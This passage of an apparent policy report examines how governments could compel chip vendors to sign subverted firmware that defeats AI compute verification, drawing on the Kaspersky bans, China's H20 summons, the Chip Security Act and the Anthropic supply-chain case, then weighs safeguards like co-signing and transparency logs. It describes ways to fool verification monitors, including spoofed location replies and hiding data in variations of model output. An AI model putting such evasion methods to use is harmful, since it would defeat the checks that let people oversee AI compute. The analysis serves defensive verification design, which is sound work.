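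Unlike China's, EU reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold, but it can delay this if sharing them more widely would create a security risk. The fuller notice describes the flaw and the attack in general terms. The Act does not forbid researchers from telling foreigners about a flaw. Its fines are much larger than China's, at up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

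The European duty carries a smaller version of the same risk. While legislators were negotiating the Act in 2023, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that government agencies could misuse a shared store of unpatched flaws for spying. The final text still requires reports before a patch exists. But the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so it does not reveal to governments the flaws that only the vendor has found, which are the most valuable to a state that wants to subvert a chip unnoticed.

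### Verification hardware whose maker reports flaws in China

The regulation adds little to the risk for Chinese-made chips in Chinese data centres, because the government could ask the vendor for signed firmware. It matters more for American-made chips in those data centres, which the United States would rely on to check China's compliance. China cannot easily order a vendor in California to sign firmware, but if the vendor's Chinese subsidiary reports a suitable flaw, the data centre's operator has the machines and the time to exploit it.

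The regulation does not specify whether the subsidiary must report flaws that only its American parent knows about. Because the subsidiary cannot report flaws it does not know about, a vendor could withhold information about unpatched firmware flaws from its Chinese staff until a fix is ready. Microsoft similarly now shares less with its Chinese partners. This would not help if the engineers who test the firmware work in Shanghai, or if a Chinese server maker found the flaw first. Withholding the information would also make it harder for local staff to support customers, and Chinese regulators might see it as evasion.

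A reported flaw is less precise than a targeted update but could affect many more chips, because every chip of a model that runs the same firmware usually has the same flaw, including chips in American data centres. China would still need access to those machines. If it got access and altered the code, an investigator would find no vendor's signature on the altered code, and the vendor could truthfully say that it had signed nothing for any government.

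The rules could also leave treaty inspectors unaware of flaws in Chinese-made monitoring devices installed abroad. Article 7 requires the maker to warn affected users promptly if they need to update their firmware, while Article 9 forbids giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreigners other than a product's provider. A foreign data centre that owned the devices could claim a warning as a user, but inspectors who only read the devices' reports might not be able to. They could go on trusting those reports while Chinese ministries already knew how to falsify them. An agreement could name the inspectors as users, but even then the maker might tell them nothing specific until it had a patch.

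## Kaspersky, Nvidia and Anthropic: distrust of a supplier's control over updates

Governments often act against a supplier before anyone has caught it signing subverted code. The United States removed the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from government computers in 2017 and banned the company's software nationwide in 2024. China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in an AI chip. In 2026 the Pentagon designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In each case the government acted on what the supplier's control over its product might allow, and published no evidence that the supplier had misused an update.

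### The removal of Kaspersky from federal computers

Like firmware, antivirus software has almost complete access to a machine, and its maker can change it after the sale. Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, was one of the world's four largest security vendors. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security told most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. In December Congress barred every federal agency from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or service, starting in October 2018.

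Jeanette Manfra, a Homeland Security official, had given Congress three reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies request or compel the company's help, and antivirus software had broad access to the computers it protected. Another witness testified that Russia's surveillance laws could expose Kaspersky's customers even without the company's cooperation.

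Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished a named company without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems. The trial judge dismissed the case, stressing the government's need to act swiftly against "perceived threats" (*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018).

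The appeals court agreed with her in November. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, accepted that Congress could not know whether the products would have caused harm, but wrote that it did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". He saw a "not insignificant probability" that Kaspersky's products could have compromised federal systems, and the damage could have been very large. He weighed that risk against a fairly limited burden, since the law covered only the government's own computers and everyone else could still buy the software.

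Kaspersky had suggested milder measures, such as a ban with an end date or a condition that it stop operating in Russia. Tatel replied that each of these would either leave federal computers less secure or hardly help the company. Kaspersky also complained that other security companies did business in Russia. Tatel answered that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's Russian ties as different "in degree and kind", and could deal with the most urgent threat first.

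The judges did not require proof of misuse, but they did not find that Kaspersky was dangerous either. The legal test was whether Congress aimed to protect security or was using it as a pretext for punishment. Kaspersky's separate challenge to the Homeland Security directive might have led a court to examine the department's evidence, but the judges dismissed that challenge because the wider statute would have kept the products out of federal computers anyway.

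In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find classified files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky denied helping the hackers. Tatel's assessment of the risk does not mention the episode and does not depend on the reports being true.

### The nationwide ban of 2024

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products for all American customers. It was the department's first ban under a rule that lets it block technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. According to the law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), the department must consider the threat, the nature of the vulnerability and whether anything else could reduce the risk.

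The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) sets out the department's reasons, which form a chain:

1. Russia is a foreign adversary that has shown both the intent and the ability to sabotage American systems.
2. Kaspersky designs, develops and supplies much of its software from Russia, where its founder and majority owner lives.
3. Russian law compels companies to help the FSB, the country's security service. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with the FSB's requests.
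4. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Kaspersky controls its updates.
5. Russia could therefore use Kaspersky to read sensitive files or to install malware through an update.

The last step is an inference from the other four. The department had questioned Kaspersky under subpoena and reviewed public sources and unclassified government information, but its published reasons do not describe any case in which Russia used the software this way or cite a Russian law that specifically requires companies to alter an update. The department considered it enough that Kaspersky had a general duty to help the FSB and the technical ability to do so.

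The Bureau of Industry and Security also worried that Kaspersky could leave chosen customers open to attack by delaying the data that its software uses to recognise new malware. A chip vendor could do the same by withholding a firmware patch from one data centre. The operator would have no suspicious file to examine, and attestation would correctly show the latest version that the operator had received. Kaspersky could also help Russian hackers without changing its code, by telling them which devices ran vulnerable software.

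Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. The department answered that employees in Russia would still have access, that the company's leaders could change internal policies at any time, and that engineers could design weaknesses into the source code. It rejected the technical measures because none was "completely effective". No safeguard for verification hardware could meet that standard, because any safeguard can fail.

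The ban stopped new sales on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September. It did not cover Kaspersky's training courses and other purely informational services, which give the company no access to a customer's computer. The department therefore based the ban on the combination of Russian jurisdiction and technical access.

A Chinese official could apply most of this reasoning to an American chip vendor. The United States is a rival with an advanced hacking programme, American law can compel companies to assist intelligence agencies, and firmware runs at an even deeper level than the kernel. American powers are more narrowly limited on paper, however, and a vendor can challenge them in court. A foreign operator can take more reassurance from being able to isolate the chips in its data centre and decide when to update them, whereas antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker.

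### China's summons of NVIDIA over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20, an AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish a technical finding or identify a compromised chip.

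NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also opposed adding them. He argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that was designed to give the government access and turned out to have security flaws. He distinguished an off switch from a phone's lost-device finder, which the owner chooses to use.

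No public evidence contradicts NVIDIA's denial, but the denial covered only the chips as sold. An H20 with no backdoor when sold could still accept subverted firmware later, because its signature check is designed to accept firmware that NVIDIA has signed. To answer that concern, NVIDIA would have had to explain what it would do if the American government ordered it to sign such an update, and it could not credibly promise to disobey a lawful order.

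China also had commercial reasons to cast doubt on the H20. Beijing wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, and Washington, which had blocked sales of the H20 in April, had agreed to allow them again only two weeks before the summons. Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chip in the following weeks. The security worry may well have been sincere, but the regulator had a reason to raise it either way. Chinese customers still bought some American hardware. NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its most recent quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

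### The Chip Security Act

The Chinese regulator was presumably referring to the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress had introduced in May 2025. The bill aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. The version under discussion in November 2026 allowed facility inspections, written assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Inspections and written assurances would not require firmware changes.

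Signals from the chips work by timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres.

A reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several landmarks narrows the location to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

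The location check also needs proof that the right chip replied, which the chip can provide by signing the reply with its own secret key. If the vendor signed firmware that let another machine use that key, a machine in Singapore could reply for a chip in Shenzhen and make the chip appear to be in Singapore. The check therefore depends on the vendor's honesty, as do the other reports that verification hardware would produce.

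CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends timed signals backed by physical inspections. It concludes that such a system would produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its limitations. To avoid conflicts of interest, the report proposes that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the servers, which would separate the system from the vendor but not from the American government.

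The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it. If Foster's account is right, it doesn't show that NVIDIA has already built such a feature, but it gives a foreign buyer some reason to doubt what the industry says in public about the limits of its chips.

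By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with restrictions on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Faisal wrote the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders might release the text within days. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet voted on the Act and its final wording was not public.

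### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, without waiting for the law, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs and can indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA described the software as optional and said it could read data from a GPU but not change the chip's settings. Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

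On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also banned Kaspersky. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

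NVIDIA made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a rule to stop foreigners from getting around the controls by renting restricted chips remotely, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The timing suggests that political pressure influenced the company, although no statute or published order required it to impose Fleet Intelligence. Governments can often get what they want from a vendor without using formal powers, as critics of China's National Intelligence Law have argued about Huawei.

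### Why China may not trust an openly legislated feature

A location check that Congress requires is public, unlike a secret targeted update. Foreign buyers can read the law and decide not to buy the chip. If every customer receives the same firmware, they can compare copies. The vendor can explain what the feature does without breaking a gag order, and researchers can publish any faults they find. The victim of a targeted update does not know that there is anything to look for.

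Tracking smuggled chips can make a secret update easier, even if the tracking is lawful and public. To send a subverted image only to its target, a vendor needs to know which customer has which chip, and a system that regularly confirms each chip's identity and location would supply much of that information. It might also require a network connection that the operator would otherwise have kept closed. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, and American lawmakers could fairly say that tracking the chips is ordinary law enforcement and that China has no legitimate complaint about it.

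China also cannot be sure that the public description is complete. NVIDIA's firmware is mostly closed-source, so a foreign buyer could confirm that a chip answers location requests but could not easily rule out other functions. Publishing the monitoring software's source code would let buyers inspect only that software, because the firmware beneath it would stay closed.

American politicians have also discussed stronger controls. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act required the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips enforced such a licence, whoever issued it could stop the chips from working by refusing to renew the licence. Within a year of launching Fleet Intelligence as an optional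 tool, NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers to use it. A Chinese buyer who expects to use a chip for five years has good reason to consider what Congress might require during that time.

Most importantly, the public law leaves the secret powers in place. Even if Congress strictly limited the location feature, a court could still issue an individual surveillance order under FISA. China would therefore have no assurance about the next signed update, even if the feature were exactly what the law describes.

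Location checks could still be useful in an agreement on AI. The Chip Security Act is an export control that the United States would impose on China, so China has little reason to help it succeed. An agreement could use the same timing method, with terms negotiated by both sides and servers that both could inspect. China would still worry about compelled signing, but it would have consented to the feature and would receive similar information about American chips in return.

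### The Defense Production Act and Anthropic

The Anthropic dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed press reports that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. The Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the threats contradictory because they treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

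The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, allows the president to require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before other work. He can give the order to anyone he finds capable of doing the job, without a judge's prior approval. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

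It is much less clear whether the Act could force a company to alter its product. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon's best case would therefore have been to order the existing version of Claude and argue that Anthropic's limits on use were not regular terms of sale. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been for a product that Anthropic did not sell.

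The government could cite General Motors, which President Trump ordered in March 2020 to accept contracts for ventilators, although it normally made cars. But GM was already preparing to make ventilators with a medical company, so its case is weak evidence that the government can compel a supplier that objects to the product itself. No court appears to have decided whether the Defense Production Act covers an unwanted change to software. The Pentagon went ahead with the supply-chain designation, and no order against Anthropic under the Act has become public.

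As in Apple's case under the All Writs Act, much would depend on whether the chip vendor already provides what the government wants, such as signed debug firmware. The Defense Production Act's definition of "materials" helps the government because it includes technical information and services connected with using a product. A vendor told to write firmware that falsifies its own reports could answer that it has never offered such firmware.

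The Defense Production Act could be more useful than FISA to an American government that wanted to hide a treaty violation. FISA orders must serve intelligence collection, while the Act requires only a purpose related to national defence, which it defines broadly. The Act applies regardless of where the target is or whether the vendor provides a communications service. It contains no gag order, but the government could classify the contract. Still, Congress wrote the law to get factories to supply the government, and a judge might well refuse to treat deceiving foreign inspectors as a purchase of goods or services.

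### The ruling on Anthropic's control over its models

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The same court had ruled against Kaspersky in 2018.

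In Kaspersky's case, the United States feared that a hostile government could compel the supplier. Anthropic is an American company, and the Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic itself might interfere with a model the military relied on. The law behind the designation covers this concern because its definition of supply-chain risk includes sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under another law, which refers to an "adversary". In August a federal court in California ruled that that designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

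Anthropic denied having the control the government feared. According to press reports in March, it told the California court that it had no backdoor or remote off switch for the copies of Claude on military systems, and that it could not install an update there without the approval of the government and its cloud provider. If that is accurate, the Pentagon could already refuse an unwanted update, which is a safeguard a relying state would want. It would still have had trouble checking a new version before approving it, because nobody can yet inspect an AI model thoroughly enough to find every behaviour its maker may have trained into it.

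The ruling is a less settled precedent than Kaspersky's. One judge dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The California decision is also a warning that officials can use the language of supply-chain security to punish a company for other reasons. Many Americans had the same suspicion about China's treatment of the H20.

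China can now quote the American government's own argument, whatever happens on rehearing. If the Pentagon regards an American company's influence over its own product as a security risk, a Chinese ministry can hardly be expected to trust NVIDIA's influence over chips in Chinese data centres. American negotiators could reply that Anthropic openly disagreed with its customer and NVIDIA has not. But NVIDIA is subject to orders from a rival government, which seems a stronger reason for China to worry than a contract dispute was for the Pentagon.

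### How much proof a relying state needs

The American decisions required a credible way to cause serious harm, but no proof that anyone had used it. China's regulator published even less evidence when it summoned NVIDIA, although demanding an explanation is a milder step than a ban. A relying state could follow these precedents and reject foreign verification hardware, citing the supplier's legal duties and control over updates.

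That low standard makes sense when a product is easy to replace. Let *p* be the probability that someone will misuse the supplier's access, *L* the loss if they do, and *C* the cost of giving up the product. Refusing the product is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If replacing an antivirus program across a government costs $20 million and a major breach would cost $20 billion, the government should switch when the probability of misuse is above 0.1%. Nobody can prove or disprove such a small probability, so it is reasonable to decide based on the supplier's access and legal position.

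A state that refuses verification hardware may lose the whole agreement. If that would be half as bad as relying on falsified reports, then C / L is one half, and the state should refuse only if it thinks misuse is more likely than not. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the Kaspersky standard does not carry over directly. Federal agencies could choose an antivirus company from a friendlier country, but the United States and China would have trouble finding a chip vendor that neither they nor their allies could pressure. If both insisted on "completely effective" safeguards, neither could accept any hardware.

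The probability of misuse also depends on how the relying state uses the hardware. A rival is less likely to order a subverted update if the relying state has a good chance of catching it or can check the chips' reports against other evidence. The Commerce Department could reject Kaspersky's safeguards because they left some risk, but a relying state would need to estimate how much safeguards reduce the risk.

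Accusing another state of cheating requires much stronger evidence than declining to buy its chips, because a false accusation could end a working agreement, while a country that refuses a safe product loses only money or convenience. The materials in the Kaspersky cases would not be enough, because they described only what Russia could do. An accuser would need something like a captured firmware image with the vendor's signature, a demonstration that it falsifies reports, and evidence connecting it to a government order. The vendor's government could classify evidence of the order, so the accuser might be able to prove that the firmware was malicious but not who had asked for it.

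## Protecting verification hardware from an order to its maker

No technical safeguard can stop a government from ordering its own chip vendor to sign subverted firmware. The useful safeguards make the vendor's signature insufficient by itself or hard to use secretly. Promises from the vendor or its government are much weaker, because secrecy laws can prevent the vendor from telling anyone that a promise has been broken.

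AI verification researchers have noticed the problem but have written little about the law. Baker and colleagues consider a government colluding with the designers, manufacturers and users of its own country's chips, and conclude that a state relying on the verification would need a way to revoke the designer's signing key. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) assesses only technical feasibility and leaves aside law and sovereignty.

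Much of the detailed work concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. In these designs, a separate processor checks how an AI chip is used, and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists FlexHEGs among the technologies that need more research.

The value of each safeguard depends on whose data centre holds the chip. The main risks are leaks and sabotage if the chip is in the data centre of the state that relies on it, and false reports if it is in that state's rival's.

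### Firmware fixed at manufacture

A maker can put the firmware in read-only memory with no way to update it, so that an order to sign an update achieves nothing. The government would then have to intervene before production, when it might not know where each unit was going. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody can steer a compromised batch to a chosen buyer.

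The relying state would still have to check what the factory built. Cankaya mentions an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious function by changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon. The change added no circuitry and was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that none was sufficient alone.

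The main drawback is that any flaw in the firmware lasts as long as the device. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The parties also could not change what the firmware checks if they renegotiated their agreement.

Fixed firmware therefore suits a small device with one job better than it suits an AI chip. Cankaya proposes network taps whose unchangeable circuits recognise the structure of network traffic and compute hashes of the contents without interpreting them. Such a device has little code that could contain a flaw, and replacing it would be much cheaper than replacing the chips it monitors.

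### Revoking the vendor's key on delivery

Another option is to keep updates but stop the device from accepting the vendor's signature. When the hardware arrives, inspectors would load a new public key and permanently disable the vendor's. The vendor could still obey an order to sign subverted firmware, but the device would reject that firmware.

Ordinary computers already allow something similar. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) describes Secure Boot, a standard check on the software that starts a computer. The manufacturer usually installs the "platform key" at the top of the system, but the owner can replace it. The platform key approves a second key, which controls the lists of permitted and forbidden software. But replacing these keys changes only who approves the start-up software. The manufacturer still wrote the firmware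 that performs the check and may still be able to update it.

A chip might also have a second route, such as the signed debug tokens that NVIDIA uses for some network products. Inspectors could try to load a firmware image signed with the old key and confirm that the device rejects it, but this test would not reveal a key they did not know about.

Deciding who should hold the new key is also difficult. If an American data-centre operator holds it, the US government can give its order to the operator instead of the vendor. If China holds it, China could load spying firmware into American data centres. Revocation transfers the vendor's power to whoever holds the new key, unless several parties share that power.

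The vendor would usually still have to write security patches, since it has the source code and the engineers. The new keyholder would then have to decide whether to sign code it might not be able to read. Revocation also has to happen before an order arrives, which may be difficult for a company that must tell the British government about planned changes.

### Co-signing by both states

Co-signing means that several parties must approve a firmware update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a procedure in which the device computes the firmware's hash and checks each signature against a list of *n* authorised signers. It accepts the firmware when *k* different signers on the list have provided valid signatures. If the device requires signatures from the vendor, the United States and China, the United States cannot get an update accepted by ordering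 the vendor to sign it, because China must also sign.

Requiring signatures from several parties is an older idea than AI verification. Bitcoin and the encryption program PGP can attach several signatures to one transaction or message. The anonymity network Tor uses a similar rule for its list of relays, the computers that carry users' traffic. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2015) reported that Tor's software accepted a list only if a majority of nine servers had signed it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) applied the idea to AI, proposing firmware that several parties would sign and renew periodically.

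The choice of *k* matters a great deal. Let *a* be the number of signers that state A can compel, including companies in its jurisdiction, and *b* the number that state B can compel. State A cannot force through an update alone if

a < k.

State B cannot block a patch that everyone else wants if

n − b ≥ k.

If one state or the other controls each signer, then n − b = a, and the second condition becomes a ≥ k, which contradicts the first. Two rivals that split all the keys between them therefore cannot protect themselves from each other's orders without giving each other a veto.

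A neutral signer avoids the contradiction. If the device needs signatures from any two of the United States, China and a third country, neither rival can approve or block an update alone. But the third country can side with one rival and impose firmware on the other. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto because a majority could otherwise, for example, throttle a type of chip that mainly one state uses.

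Co-signing stops the simple case, in which the vendor signs a subverted image that the other state never sees. It does not help if the other state approves an image whose malicious function looks like an ordinary bug, so co-signers need the source code and time to study it. They also need to examine any change to the list of signers, because one bad update could remove them. Co-signing does not protect against flaws already in the firmware, including any that a vendor has reported to Chinese ministries.

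### How a veto delays security patches

Suppose the vendor finds a serious flaw and sends a patch to the United States and China for approval. Either state could work out the flaw from the patch and attack the other's unpatched chips while delaying its own signature. Even an honest review takes time, during which the chips remain vulnerable.

An emergency procedure that skipped the rival's signature would defeat the purpose of requiring it, because a government that wanted to subvert the chips would declare an emergency. The parties could instead switch off the affected chips until both had approved the patch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly requires operators to power down hardware when verification no longer gives enough assurance, with inspectors or another approved method confirming that it stays off. Switching off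 the chips would be safe but expensive, and a state could hurt its rival just by reviewing patches slowly.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a system with higher stakes, in which firmware expires after about three months and the chip locks unless its owner installs an approved replacement. The expiry makes every owner adopt new rules, but a state could eventually shut down its rival's chips by refusing to sign the replacement. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would have a strong incentive to do this.

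Letting a smaller group of signers extend the old firmware would reduce that danger, but a state might then secretly extend an old version with weaker rules and keep using it after everyone had agreed to replace it. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

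An agreement that requires only reports can avoid much of this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that updates can be voluntary if the device only attests to how its owner uses the chips, because the report identifies the firmware version in use. If there is no expiry date, vetoing an update would leave old flaws in place but would not stop the data centre from working.

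### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

A transparency log lets the vendor remain the only signer but makes every signed version public. The device refuses any update that does not appear in a permanent public log, an approach the ACLU calls binary transparency. If the vendor signs a special image for one Chinese data centre, it must publish a log entry that China can see, or the device will reject the image.

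Logs of this kind grew out of problems with website certificates, which browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and used its systems to impersonate popular websites. A system called Certificate Transparency now records website certificates in public logs so that a site's owner can look for false ones. Tools that log software updates in the same way are fairly new and not widely tested, according to the ACLU's undated guide.

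Syta and colleagues identified a weakness in relying on logs alone. An attacker who coerces signatures from one certificate company and two log operators can show a target a false version of the log. Checking a log also requires an internet connection, which an attacker may control and an isolated data centre may not have.

Syta and colleagues proposed witness co-signing to solve both problems. Before the vendor releases an update, many independent witnesses record it and add their signatures. The device can check these signatures offline. Witnesses need only confirm that they have seen the update and that it passes simple tests, such as that the vendor has not already released a different image under the same version number. In an experiment with simulated network delays, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Syta and colleagues warned that governments might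 coerce vendors into sending compromised updates to particular users.

Witnesses do not have to approve the code, so they barely delay a security patch and have no real veto. But they do not stop a malicious update either. A vendor could log subverted firmware as a routine bug fix for every customer, with a hidden function that activates only on chosen chips. The log would preserve the evidence, but someone would have to recognise it.

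Reproducible builds let a reviewer confirm that the logged firmware matches the source code they examined. Differences such as timestamps often prevent an exact match, but the ACLU lists the Linux kernel, the Apache web server and the Tor Browser among the programs whose developers have solved the problem. A company that keeps its code secret can let outside auditors compile it, or have a separate internal team repeat each build. If only the release team received an order, its firmware would then differ from the other team's build, and the other team could notice.

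A chip vendor would have to show its source code to a rival state or to auditors that the rival trusted. Vendors would resist this, though Baker and colleagues note that much of the design of leading chips has reportedly already been stolen, which may reduce the harm of disclosure. Even publishing the code may not expose a hidden function quickly. Readers of JAP's source code took more than seven weeks to expose its logging function.

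The log's design must also rule out images made for individual devices. If every chip received a different file, the log would contain thousands of unique entries and a targeted one would not stand out. The ACLU therefore recommends giving everyone the same update and letting people copy it from many sources. The witnesses should be in several countries, because a government could order domestic log operators to cooperate with the vendor.

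Logs could help with urgent patches under a co-signing agreement. The parties might let the vendor release an emergency patch after logging it, provided the other state receives the source code immediately and can reject the device's reports from that date if it finds a problem. The other state's own chips would still be exposed during the review, unless it could choose when to install the patch.

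### Requiring the device holder's consent

A device can refuse an update until its holder approves it, for example with a physical switch or the holder's own signature. This helps protect American-made chips in China. A vendor that receives an order in California cannot change the chips' firmware until a Chinese operator installs the update, and the operator can test it on a few isolated machines first.

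Requiring the operator's consent to updates does not help China check American data centres, because the operator can agree to install the subverted firmware. Even when a country is protecting its own data centres, the operator may not know what it is accepting. If it refuses every update, it may keep running vulnerable firmware, which a rival government may want. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if devices cannot return to old firmware, one state could delay adopting new rules until every other state had adopted them, and then be the only one still able to break them.

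Requiring the operator's consent to updates also gives little protection if the device needs a periodic licence to keep running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes licences that specify the oldest firmware version the chip may use. If new licences required the update, an operator could still refuse it, but its chips would stop working when the current licence ran out. A relying state that wants a real right to refuse should avoid such licences or help control who issues them.

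### Parallel devices from different jurisdictions

Each state can also supply its own device. Aarne and Petrie describe a system with two security processors, one made by each bloc to the same specification. The system locks if their outputs differ. If Washington ordered the American maker to falsify a report, the Chinese processor would still produce the true one. Washington would need to subvert both processors in the same way, but it has no legal power over the Chinese maker.

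The processors would need an enclosure that both sides trust, or two nested enclosures. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie have the cost rise from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI hardware. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, developed a design in which neither state has to trust the other's electronics. If China were checking an American data centre, it would work roughly as follows:

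1. A monitoring device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. A processor that China trusts hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to China.
3. An optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the American operator a copy of those hashes. The operator recomputes them to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. An American device re-sends the hashes on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry a hidden message. A second splitter lets the Chinese processor check that this device has not altered them.

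China can later choose hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to Chinese officials. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

This design handles compelled signing better than the others because it assumes that each side's hardware serves the interests of its own government. Cankaya chose it partly because nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. He recommends that a state treat any processor made outside its jurisdiction as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

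The system has not been built or tested. It monitors what leaves the data centre, so it cannot directly detect hidden computing inside. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator running 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits per second in the small random variations of an AI model's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect this rate to fall as methods for reproducing a model's answers improve. The design assumes that guards and sensors rule out any other connection.

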